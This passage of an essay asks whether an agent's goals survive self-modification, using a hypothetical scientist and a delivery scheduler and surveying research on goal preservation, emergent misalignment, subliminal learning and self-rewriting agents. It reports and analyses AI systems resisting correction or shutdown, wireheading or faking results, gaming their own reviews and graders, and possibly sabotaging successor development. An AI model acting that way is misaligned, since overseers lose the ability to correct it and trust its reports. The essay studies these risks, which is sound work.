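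Fallenstein and Soares's approach suggests making claims about all of the successor's possible actions together, and never relying on a claim about a particular one. Such a claim has the form "whatever it does will have passed test X". For example, Deep Blue's programmers didn't need to know the position or the move to say that the program would always play the move its search rated best.

One design makes such a claim true by construction. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a safe default action and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The component may suggest a different action, but it must attach a proof that the expected utility of its suggestion is at least as high as that of the default. The agent checks the proof, and if it fails, the agent takes the default. Anyone who trusts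 the checking can conclude that the agent will do at least as well as the default, without knowing what the component will suggest. (If the successor relies on the same kind of proof, a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes this conclusion harder to prove.)

The scheduling program could use the new planner in this way:

1. The old planner draws up a schedule for the day, which serves as the default.
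2. The new planner suggests another schedule.
3. The program scores both schedules with its full utility function.
4. If the new schedule scores at least as high, the program sends it to the drivers. Otherwise it sends the old one.

Suppose the old planner's schedule scores 72. The new planner, which gets its speed from a quick estimate, produces a schedule that it estimates at 90 but whose full score is only 65, so the program uses the old planner's schedule. The next day the old planner's schedule again scores 72, but the new planner's has a full score of 85, so the program uses the new one. Whatever the new planner produces, the schedule used will score at least as high as the old planner's. This is practical because scoring a schedule is much easier than finding a good one, although the engineers must keep running the old planner.

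In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a similar requirement for self-modifying programs, that each modification carry a proof. Mara can't ask for a proof about her brain, but she could arrange in advance for an independent laboratory to test anything the new Mara wants to add to the water. She could then predict that whatever the new Mara adds will have passed the tests, without guessing what it will be. This protects the town only if the new Mara can't talk the laboratory into skipping the tests, and it doesn't constrain her other decisions.

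### When the forecast fails

Any of these forecasts can fail if the agent has misidentified the goal. For example, a strong chess player rated 400 points above a child has an expected score of 0.91, but she might lose on purpose during a lesson because she wants the child to enjoy the game. Greater skill makes the forecast worse in this case, because a stronger player can lose on purpose more reliably.

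Soares and Fallenstein describe how this could happen to a system that learns its goals from examples. Suppose its training data label happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that look happy are good, and the system might then build large numbers of smiling mechanical figures. Someone could notice the danger in advance, because the data contain no example of something that looks happy but isn't a happy person. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a system that looks for such gaps and asks its operators about them.

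Mara can check her own past for the same warning sign. If every project that made the water safer also won her praise, her record fits a desire for safe water and a desire for praise equally well. She should look for an occasion when she had to give up one for the other. If she can't find one, her forecast could be wrong even if the treatment doesn't change her goals.

A forecast can also fail because new abilities give the successor options that the old agent never considered. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying and selecting them, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed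 relevant, so testing it in such a simulation would not have revealed the possibility.

The scheduling program's check has a similar weakness. The old planner always sent a van to restock the depot in the evening, so nobody thought to include the depot's stock in the utility function. The new planner skips this trip and uses the van for deliveries, which raises the day's score from 72 to 85. The next morning the depot is half empty, so even the old planner could score only 50. The new planner's schedule scores 55 and passes. Both days' schedules have passed the check, but their average score is 70, lower than the 72 a day that the old planner would have scored alone.

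To spot this beforehand, the program could list everything the new planner can change and check which items the test doesn't measure. The depot's stock would be one of them. The engineers could also let a copy of the new planner look two days ahead, then three, then four. If each step produces a kind of schedule that nobody had listed, they should expect more surprises at ten days. A lack of surprises would be weaker evidence, because the copy works in a simulation that may leave out whatever the planner would exploit.

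The remaining danger is that the agent has no record of the successor's results, or uses another system's record instead. Kasparov took two-thirds of the points in his 1996 match against Deep Blue, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points. A forecast based on that lead would have given Deep Blue two of the six points in the 1997 rematch, but Deep Blue won. Six games are a small sample. IBM had also greatly improved the machine between the matches, so the forecast would have relied on a predecessor's results.

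A formula still produces an estimate when this happens. With a lead of 2,000 points, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 0.99999, even if nobody has recorded games between players so far apart. The agent therefore has to check whether its record comes from the same version of the successor, doing similar work at a similar level of ability. It should also be wary if the estimate changes greatly with the choice of comparison, as Mara's did when she looked for precedents.

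Mara could start a record of her own by taking a small first dose. She could then work for a month on engineering problems that her colleagues had already solved and compare her results with her earlier ones. This would help her predict how well a slightly enhanced Mara achieves goals set by others, but she would learn little about which goals the fully enhanced Mara would set for herself.

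## Predicting whether the successor will keep your goals

To predict whether her goals would survive, Mara can start with a well-known argument about AI. It is somewhat reassuring, because it implies that an intelligent agent has good reason to protect its goals, whatever they are.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent judges a change to itself, like any other action, by its current goals. A successor with different goals would pursue those instead, so less of what the agent now wants would get done. Omohundro gave an example in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), of an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them, after which it would work against its original goal.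 An agent therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything.

The argument requires three things of the agent:

1. Its goals are explicit enough for it to check whether a successor shares them.
2. It can foresee what a change would do to those goals.
3. It controls the change, so it can refuse one that would alter them.

Omohundro expects agents that lack explicit goals to acquire them. A system whose goals are buried in an algorithm would realise that its later versions will modify themselves too, and it would make those goals explicit so that the later versions could serve them. The program that schedules blood deliveries already has explicit goals, and it can partly foresee the effects of a change by testing a copy. Mara's goals are less explicit, she can't test a copy of herself, and she is less able to foresee what the treatment will do. She can refuse the treatment,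 but she can't accept it and refuse one of its effects.

### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* examines what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent chooses at each step an action in the world and the utility function or policy it will use next. The paper compares three kinds of agent, and the last column below applies each to Mara's choice, assuming that her goals have a 0.3 chance of surviving and that a successor with altered goals would be fully satisfied with her life.

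| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future actions to come from | Value of the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goals it will have then | its present self or its successor (the result is the same) | 100 |
| Ignorant | its present goals | its present self | 60 |
| Realistic | its present goals | its successor | 30 |

A hedonistic Mara gives both enhanced outcomes 100, so she accepts the treatment whatever *p* is. If she could choose her new goals, she would choose ones that any life would satisfy. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the agent averages 0.5 per step by playing well. Playing on is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, and the replacement is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.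 No policy can score more than 10, so the agent makes the replacement and has no further reason to play well.

An ignorant Mara predicts the future as if her present self would keep making the decisions. She overlooks both the better reasoning and the risk to her goals, so the treatment looks as good as staying, and she might take it on a whim. A more likely human error is to foresee the sharper mind but assume it will want the same things, which makes the treatment look worth 100. Projection bias, which makes people underestimate changes in their tastes, would push Mara towards this mistake.

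The realistic Mara compares 100*p* with 60, as she did at the start, and refuses. A realistic chess agent would also leave its utility function unchanged, because a version that rated every move as good would win fewer games.

The paper's main result is that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic agent. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent starts with the best possible policy by its present utility function, taking the effects of self-modification into account.
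2. Suppose it considers a successor that would act worse, by that function, in some situation that might arise.
3. Keeping its present policy would do at least as well in every situation and better in that one, so it has a higher expected utility.
4. The agent therefore rejects the successor. Any successor it does accept acts equally well and, by the same reasoning, chooses its own successor equally well.

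The agent may still change in ways that don't affect its goals, such as running faster. Bill Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. A later proof covers every optimal policy, so the agent is safe even if it chooses among them at random.

This result gives Mara limited reassurance, because the model assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A realistic Mara would never knowingly choose altered goals, but she would accept the treatment at *p* = 0.7, with a 0.3 chance of losing her goals. Her wish to keep them doesn't justify raising *p*. The proof also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. The chess agent could keep its utility function and alter the chessboard program to report wins.

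Realistic agents also protect goals that ought to change. Suppose the engineers discover that they left the drivers' rest out of the scheduling program's utility function. The program would judge the correction by its present function, which gives rest no value, and would resist it because drivers who rest make fewer deliveries. If the treatment altered Mara's goals, her successor would have the same reason to protect the new ones.

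### Goals that other agents can see

Omohundro mentioned three exceptions to his argument. An agent might have a goal about its utility function itself, such as wanting the stored function to have the value zero. It might also delete part of a very large function to save memory. He thought both cases unlikely. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, arises when other agents can see what the agent wants. An agent that visibly acquires a desire for revenge may never have to act on it, because others will be afraid to attack.

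Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They argue that an agent will usually want to change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old ones. This normally requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its goals.

An agent can sometimes serve its current goals better by changing them than by acting as if they had changed. Suppose the scheduling program gets blood to 70 patients a day in its own hospitals. A neighbouring group's program offers to pool their vans, which would raise this to 80, if the first program will count both groups' patients equally. A promise isn't enough, because once the vans were pooled, the first program would score higher by sending them all to its own hospitals. If the neighbour can read its code, the first program has to really change its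 goals to get the deal. The change is worth making even by its old goals, since 10 more of its own patients would get blood each day.

A later change could then ruin the original goal. Suppose the pooled vans also reach 80 of the neighbour's patients. The new function averages the two figures, so it gives 80. A third group offers a large fleet on condition that both programs serve only the neighbour's hospitals, where they could reach 200 patients. The average would rise to (0 + 200) ÷ 2 = 100, so the program accepts, and its own hospitals get nothing. Miller and colleagues describe a similar sequence with agents that make paperclips and thumbtacks. They suggest that the first change include a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by the original function.

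Changing one's goals can also backfire immediately. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both feel that way, they will both get nothing. An agent would serve its old goals even better by only pretending to change, or by hiding code that would later restore them, so its partners will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues also suggest that extreme competition could drive agents to give up almost all their original goals in favour of ones that attract allies and deter enemies. This would happen only if slightly less successful agents perish and the agents can't agree on limits.

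All of this comes from simple games, not observed cases. It matters less for Mara than for the program because nobody can read her goals directly, although her colleagues can infer a lot from her behavior. It would matter more to her if an employer offered to pay for the treatment on condition that it made her loyal to the company.

### Goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world

An agent can also become unable to interpret its goal when it learns something new. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to work out what it wants. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and de Blanc calls this problem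 an ontological crisis.

De Blanc proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old goal. A program searches for the translation, in both directions, that makes the two models' predictions about what each action does and what the agent will see match as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new corridor's ends with the old ones and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The agent's translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

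That answer is sensible, but the example is easy because both models clearly mark the end of the corridor. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although nothing in the original goal implies that the middle square is half as good. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and is too slow for large ones.

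An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its observations, which don't change when it adopts a new theory. For example, Mara could aim for laboratory reports that show no contamination. But then a faulty laboratory that failed to detect contamination would satisfy her goal as well as clean water would.

Mara's actual goal is for fewer people to fall ill from their water. Suppose the enhanced Mara discovers that a common microbe in the water gives people slightly more colds but protects them from a serious disease of old age. A successor who counted cases of illness might remove the microbe, while one who counted years of good health would leave it in. Mara should decide in advance which of these successors counts as keeping her goal. She might put *p* at 0.5 if only the first counts and at 0.7 if either does, and that difference is enough to reverse her decision.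 Enhancement makes such discoveries more likely, since much of its purpose is to understand the world better.

### Goals that nobody has written down

Mara can't check a successor against a written goal, because she has never had one. The online essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that there are infinitely many ways to model a person's preferences, and that utility functions suit an AI someone is designing better than they suit humans. So a successor's behavior could fit one description of Mara's past choices and conflict with another that describes them equally well.

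Omohundro would advise Mara to clarify her goals first, but doing so can change them. He describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore wastes time and energy driving in circles. To become consistent, this person must give up at least one of the three preferences, and the preferences themselves don't determine which. A written goal can also leave something out. If Mara writes "as few cases of illness as possible", a successor who takes this literally might lie to the public about a minor risk to prevent a panic, which Mara would never do. She could reduce the danger by recording a range of hard decisions and her reasons, so that others can compare the successor's decisions with hers.

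### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

If goals are hard to pass on, an intelligent agent might prefer to stay as it is. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable system with different goals would threaten its AI creator just as it would threaten people.

An AI probably can't pass on its goals just by giving its successor a copy of its objective function, the formula that scored it during training. The formula probably rewards an AI only for what it does itself. If so, an AI that wants to make paper clips would create a rival that wants to make its own paper clips from the same steel.

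Another difficulty is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that only coincided with reward during training. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although only opening chests had ever earned it a reward. Similarly, an AI that learned to make paper clips by bending metal might come to value the bending. If it trained a successor with the same reward formula, the successor might discover that casting the clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would do better by the formula but would not share the first AI's goal. The first AI couldn't easily pass that goal on either, because it can't find it among its billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

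Such an AI would be in Mara's position with a low *p*, and it would refuse if it understood the risk, which Salib thinks it would. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody knows how to make a much more capable system share a given set of goals. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, they will recognise the danger before they can improve themselves. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability if the AI systems have any say in it. Even if arms races pressed them to improve, he thinks they might agree to hold back, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code.

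AI systems may have no say in whether they are enhanced. A commenter in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* accepts that an AI may be unable to build a more powerful successor that shares its values, but expects its makers to have it improve itself anyway. Developers already use older models to help build newer ones.

Some improvements pose little risk to an agent's goals. An AI could buy faster processors, or make copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib grants that faster hardware is relatively safe, although a mind that ran much faster might develop new priorities. An AI could also test a change on a copy and restore the original if something went wrong. Responding to a related suggestion on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib (posting as petersalib) pointed out that a successor with new goals would not want to go back. That problem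 is serious if the successor controls the restoration, but much less serious if the original keeps the copy confined.

Whether an AI refuses to enhance itself also depends on how much it values staying as it is. If it expects people to replace it soon, staying might be worth only 10 to it instead of 60, and the break-even probability that its successor will keep its goals falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Salib concludes instead that the same threat might lead AI systems to sabotage human efforts to build better ones. An AI that learned to pass on its goals would be free to improve itself whether or not those goals were good for people.

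Salib's argument is therefore most persuasive when an agent is considering a drastic change, such as training a new system from scratch, and can wait without much risk. Mara's case meets both conditions, because her treatment is a drastic change and nobody is threatening to replace her.

### Repairing flaws by one's own standards

Even an agent that controls every change perfectly may not end up with goals that other people would welcome. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that greater intelligence would not necessarily lead an AI to correct bad goals, because it will repair whatever it regards as a flaw by the standards it already has. If it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably doesn't want to start caring. A serial killer who became more intelligent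 and disciplined would probably be more dangerous, and drug addicts sometimes change themselves step by step into people who no longer want to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, but they attribute this to human motives that an AI would lack by default. How many of these motives an AI picks up from training is partly an empirical question, so this part of their argument is less certain than the claim that an agent starts from its own standards.

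Reflection may also remove something good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with something like human curiosity that replaces it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. Mara could make a similar mistake. Suppose one sick child upsets her more than a table of statistics does. The enhanced Mara might regard this reaction as a bias and get rid of it, then find that it had kept her working on clean water.

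### What to ask before relying on goal preservation

Mara can apply these arguments to herself by asking some specific questions before she accepts:

- **Would she take the treatment if she knew that it would make her happy but indifferent to clean water?** If so, she is scoring the future by her successor's satisfaction, and she should redo the calculation.
- **What does she know about the treatment's effect on goals?** A record of patients' decisions before and after it would be relevant. The clinic's assurance that she will still be herself would not.
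- **Which terms in her goal might a discovery undermine?** She could try "illness" and "safe" on some strange cases and write down which interpretations she would accept.
- **Does anyone gain if her goals change?** If the person offering the treatment does, she should ask for evidence from someone who doesn't.
- **Which of her traits might her successor remove as flaws?** For each one, she should consider whether she would have gone on caring about clean water without it.
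- **Could anyone reverse the treatment if her successor objected?** Mara can't rely on her successor to ask for a reversal, so if one is possible, she would have to give a friend the authority to order it before the treatment begins.

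## Testing such predictions on modified AI systems

Researchers can compare a language model, a program trained to produce text, with hundreds of modified copies of itself. They copy the model, fine-tune the copy by training it further on a small set of examples, and give both versions the same tests. Such comparisons have not been possible in large numbers with any other kind of mind, including Mara's.

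### Asking a model about itself

The simplest way for Mara to forecast her behaviour is to ask herself what she would do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found some early support for this method in language models. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own responses, and trained a second to predict the first model's responses from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it had information about itself that the records lacked, but this worked only on simple tasks. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky gambles, and the models could then describe the habit even though the training never named it. But these models described a change that had already happened, and Mara needs a description before she changes.

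A model's correct answer about itself may also come only from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked for this with nine sets of tests on nine models, three of them run both with and without extra reasoning. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The models predicted their own rates and also answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 means the predictions were no help.

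| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, after reading its own past results | 0.19 |
| Another model, after reading the same results | 0.28 |
| The model, after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
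| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

On average, the models predicted no better when the question was about themselves. This could simply mean that they all behave alike and have nothing special to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation was peculiar to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, the share would be 0.56. The estimated share was only about 0.04 on tests of capability, because the models mostly did poorly on the same subjects. But it reached about 0.97 on tests of whether a model follows a policy while carrying out a task. Self-prediction was weak there too, perhaps partly because the models were given only the opening of each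 task.

The models' answers also erred in their own favour. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The most advanced models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying their own peculiarities.

Training a model on its own record improved its predictions of its behaviour, but also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training. More encouragingly, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models that had practised predicting how edits to a question would change their answers also became better at judging whether they had relied on a planted hint. But those predictions concerned changes to the question, and Mara is considering a change to herself.

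Mara would probably do better to show a colleague her past decisions and ask for a forecast than to rely on her own. The most accurate method in the table uses measurements of how similar minds behave, and she has no such measurements.

### Forecasting what training will do

Knowing more about a planned change can make a forecast worse. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examines how well language models see the first part of a training run and predict the loss, a measure of the trained system's errors, for the rest. In one run, the loss was 0.625 when the forecast began and 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.535 from the earlier losses alone. When it also received a full description of the training, it forecast 0.210.

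According to the description, the system would go through the same data ten times. Across 47 such runs, 43 of the model's explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting, which do happen when a system sees its data repeatedly, but the model greatly overestimated how much they would lower the loss. With the same information, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast improved from 0.589 to 0.529. These forecasts concerned other systems' errors, not a model's own conduct. Still, Mara should be wary if the clinic's account of how the treatment works persuades her to expect a much larger effect than any measurement supports.

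### Narrow training with broad effects

Changes in values have been harder to foresee than changes in loss. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The models then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, Qureshi mentions models that suggested stealing cargo from ships and wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein in his crib.

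Someone who knew only that the training data contained insecure code would have predicted that the model would write more insecure code, but not that it would become misaligned. The online commentary *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* describes an experiment that helps explain why it did. Researchers trained models on other examples, in which the user asked for insecure code in order to teach a class, and these models did not become misaligned. The harm apparently arose because the original examples implied that the assistant was willing to deceive the people it was helping.

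That explanation is plausible but unsettled. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions several rival theories. One is that training makes the model adopt whichever character best fits the examples. Others are based on ordinary learning from data or the geometry of the model's internal workings.

Broad changes can also be for the better, and researchers have sometimes predicted them. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether writing about AI affects how AI behaves. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Side effects can therefore be predicted in principle, but these researchers had a specific hypothesis and knew what to measure, whereas few people would think to ask a programming assistant about Einstein.

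### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader of the insecure code might have noticed that the assistant was behaving badly, but in subliminal learning the training data shows no visible sign of the trait it passes on. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for a certain animal, produce data that never mentioned it, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers acquired the trait. In these experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student having started as the same model, which suggests that the numbers carried traces of the teacher's parameters.

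Harmless data can carry a trait because small differences in probability multiply across many examples. Suppose a model that loves owls gives a certain answer 2.1% of the time, and an ordinary model gives it 2.0% of the time. Nobody could tell from that one answer which model produced it. But if each of 150 independent answers is 1.05 times as likely to come from the owl-loving model, the whole set is 1.05^150, or about 1,500, times as likely to come from it. Training a student model on the set makes the student more likely to give those answers, which can also push it towards the trait.

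One method that Ye and colleagues use works on this principle. They instruct a teacher model to have a trait, then select from an ordinary data set the answers that this instruction makes most likely. The method succeeded for four of the eight behaviours they tried, although its inventors designed it for a different kind of data.

A full list of the training examples is therefore not enough for a human reader to foresee the result. The same could be true of Mara's treatment. The clinic might truthfully tell her about every chemical it uses, and she might still have no way to foresee how the treatment would affect her goals.

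### Searching for side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen such cases. Ye and colleagues automated the search for more. Their most direct method works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers.
2. The system fine-tunes a small model on them and measures whether an unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, has become more common.
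3. Other models judge whether the examples look natural and whether anyone reading them would expect the side effect.
4. The system keeps the most promising recipes for examples, alters them slightly and tries again.

After more capable models rechecked the results, 6,575 data sets remained. One of them consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

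Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the data sets and choose the likely side effect from a list of eight. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many data sets caused several of the listed behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%.

About 67% of the data sets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score also came from this answer. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol still clearly outperformed the researchers, scoring 57% to their 21%, against 12.5% for guessing.

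These results make training look less predictable than it usually is, because the search favoured data sets whose effects were hard to guess. Many of the effects were also small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But they also cite a case from ordinary practice, in which data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after the company had released the model.

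The search used one small model, so Ye and colleagues trained five others on the same data. Overall, 72% of the data sets produced their side effect in all five. That share was 84% for data sets whose effect the AI judges had guessed correctly, but only 53% for those whose effect none of them had guessed. If people resembled these models, another patient's experience would be least useful to Mara for predicting the side effects that nobody expected.

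### Programs that rewrite their own code

In all these experiments, someone else changed the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-modification because it writes the changes to its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test:

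1. The system picks a programming agent from its archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent takes a programming test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent with a mediocre score can therefore stay in the archive and lead to a better agent later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a programming test on which the original agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, another programming test, the best score was 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The system also beat a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, so the agents' improvements to themselves helped.

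The agents ran on language models that are now old, and the models' parameters never changed. The improvements were all in the surrounding program, such as its tools for editing files. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about whether self-modification can improve skill, but very little about whether values stored in the model's parameters would survive it.

Later systems change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the program edit the part of itself that proposes changes. The program added a lasting memory and a record of its own performance, and these additions still helped when the system moved from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics.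 The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

A system of this kind can also learn the wrong lesson from its tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave Hyperagents a contaminated set of tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for. The system then added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests.

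A score can also rise just because a system makes more attempts. The same survey notes that some self-revising programs lose their advantage over simple search when both have the same computing budget. In other cases, the score rises because the judge is unreliable. Song and colleagues (2026) found that when a model reviewed its own code and trained on the results, the reviews could become more favourable while the code got worse.

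### Drift over several updates

Changes that each look acceptable may still add up to something the original agent would have refused. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this using an 8-billion-parameter model that worked on 189 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of improvement on each. Their drift index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern of the model's answers, with the most weight on meaning. They set 0.44 as the danger level.

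The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three kinds of task. Scores rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthful answering. The model broke the researchers' rules 170 times, all in the truthful answering tasks, and in just over half of these cases it made something up.

This is weak evidence that goals stay stable. The rounds appear to have revised the model's answers without retraining the model. The index also measures how much the text changed, so it would count correcting a mistake as drift and could miss a change of motive that didn't alter the wording. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many tasks settled down within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

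The measure of success can drift too. In *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), which the survey also covers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues let a system revise its skills and its tests together. When they removed the tests' fixed reference points, one test of written reports began to pass almost everything. A separate score for the system's skills rose at the same time, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the problem.

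Drift can even come from ordinary experience, without anyone trying to change an agent's values. Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. Records of carrying out harmless tasks made the agents more inclined to take unsafe actions. Records of refusals made them safer, but also more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

In tests, some models have also acted to keep their preferences from being trained away, as one would expect from the argument that agents protect their goals. This behaviour matters more as AI does more of the work on its successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

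### What carries over to other minds

An agent that deliberately modified itself would have advantages over the models in most of these experiments. It would be trying to avoid side effects, whereas Ye and colleagues were trying to produce them. It could also test a copy and reject a change that altered its values. But its tests could still miss something important, just as the scheduling program's check missed the depot's stock.

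The results apply less directly to Mara. Fine-tuning adjusts a network's parameters to reproduce examples, whereas her treatment would act on living cells in a brain that has many ways of keeping itself stable. She has no reason to expect the same side effects and can't use any of the percentages as an estimate of *p*. Conduct may transfer between unrelated subjects only in systems that learned to imitate many different human characters.

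Training aimed at one skill also changed the language models' honesty and their treatment of other people. The clinic might argue that Mara's goals are safe because the treatment acts only on reasoning, but these results show that a change aimed at one ability can affect other traits. Mara should therefore ask the clinic to test patients for honesty, patience and concern for strangers as well as reasoning. If she starts with a small dose, she could take these tests before and after it, with someone else choosing the questions and scoring the answers.

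## How far to rely on the successor's factual judgement

Suppose a supplier offers Mara's town a cheap additive that kills microbes, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is harmless. If she knew that the enhanced Mara would be 99% confident that it was, should she be 99% confident today? That would be deference, which means adopting another agent's judgement in place of one's own. She has a practical reason to decide this before the treatment, because the town council wants to know how much authority to give her successor's reports, and afterwards the successor would be judging her own reliability.

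### The reflection principle

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their future selves as experts. His reflection principle is:

credence now in A, given that one's later credence in A will be *x* = *x*

If Mara were certain her credence would be 0.99 next year, it should be 0.99 now. If she thought 0.8 and 0.4 were equally likely, it should be 0.6, the average of the two. This is sensible if she expects her credence to change only because she learns more. For example, someone who is sure that tomorrow's newspaper will convince her a bridge has closed should plan another route now.

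Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 0.55 chance that her later credence will be 0.99. Given that it will be, her present credence that the additive is harmless is only 0.90, so she violates the principle. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets:

1. Today she agrees to sell him, for $90, a ticket that pays $100 if the additive is harmless. They call off the sale if her later credence isn't 0.99.
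2. Today she also bets that her later credence will be 0.99. She wins $4.05 if it is and loses $4.95 if it isn't, which is fair at a probability of 0.55.
3. If her later credence is 0.99, she buys the ticket back for $99.

If her credence reaches 0.99, she loses $9 on the ticket and wins $4.05 on the side bet. If it doesn't, she loses $4.95 on the side bet. Either way, she loses $4.95 overall.

### When a future belief is no guide

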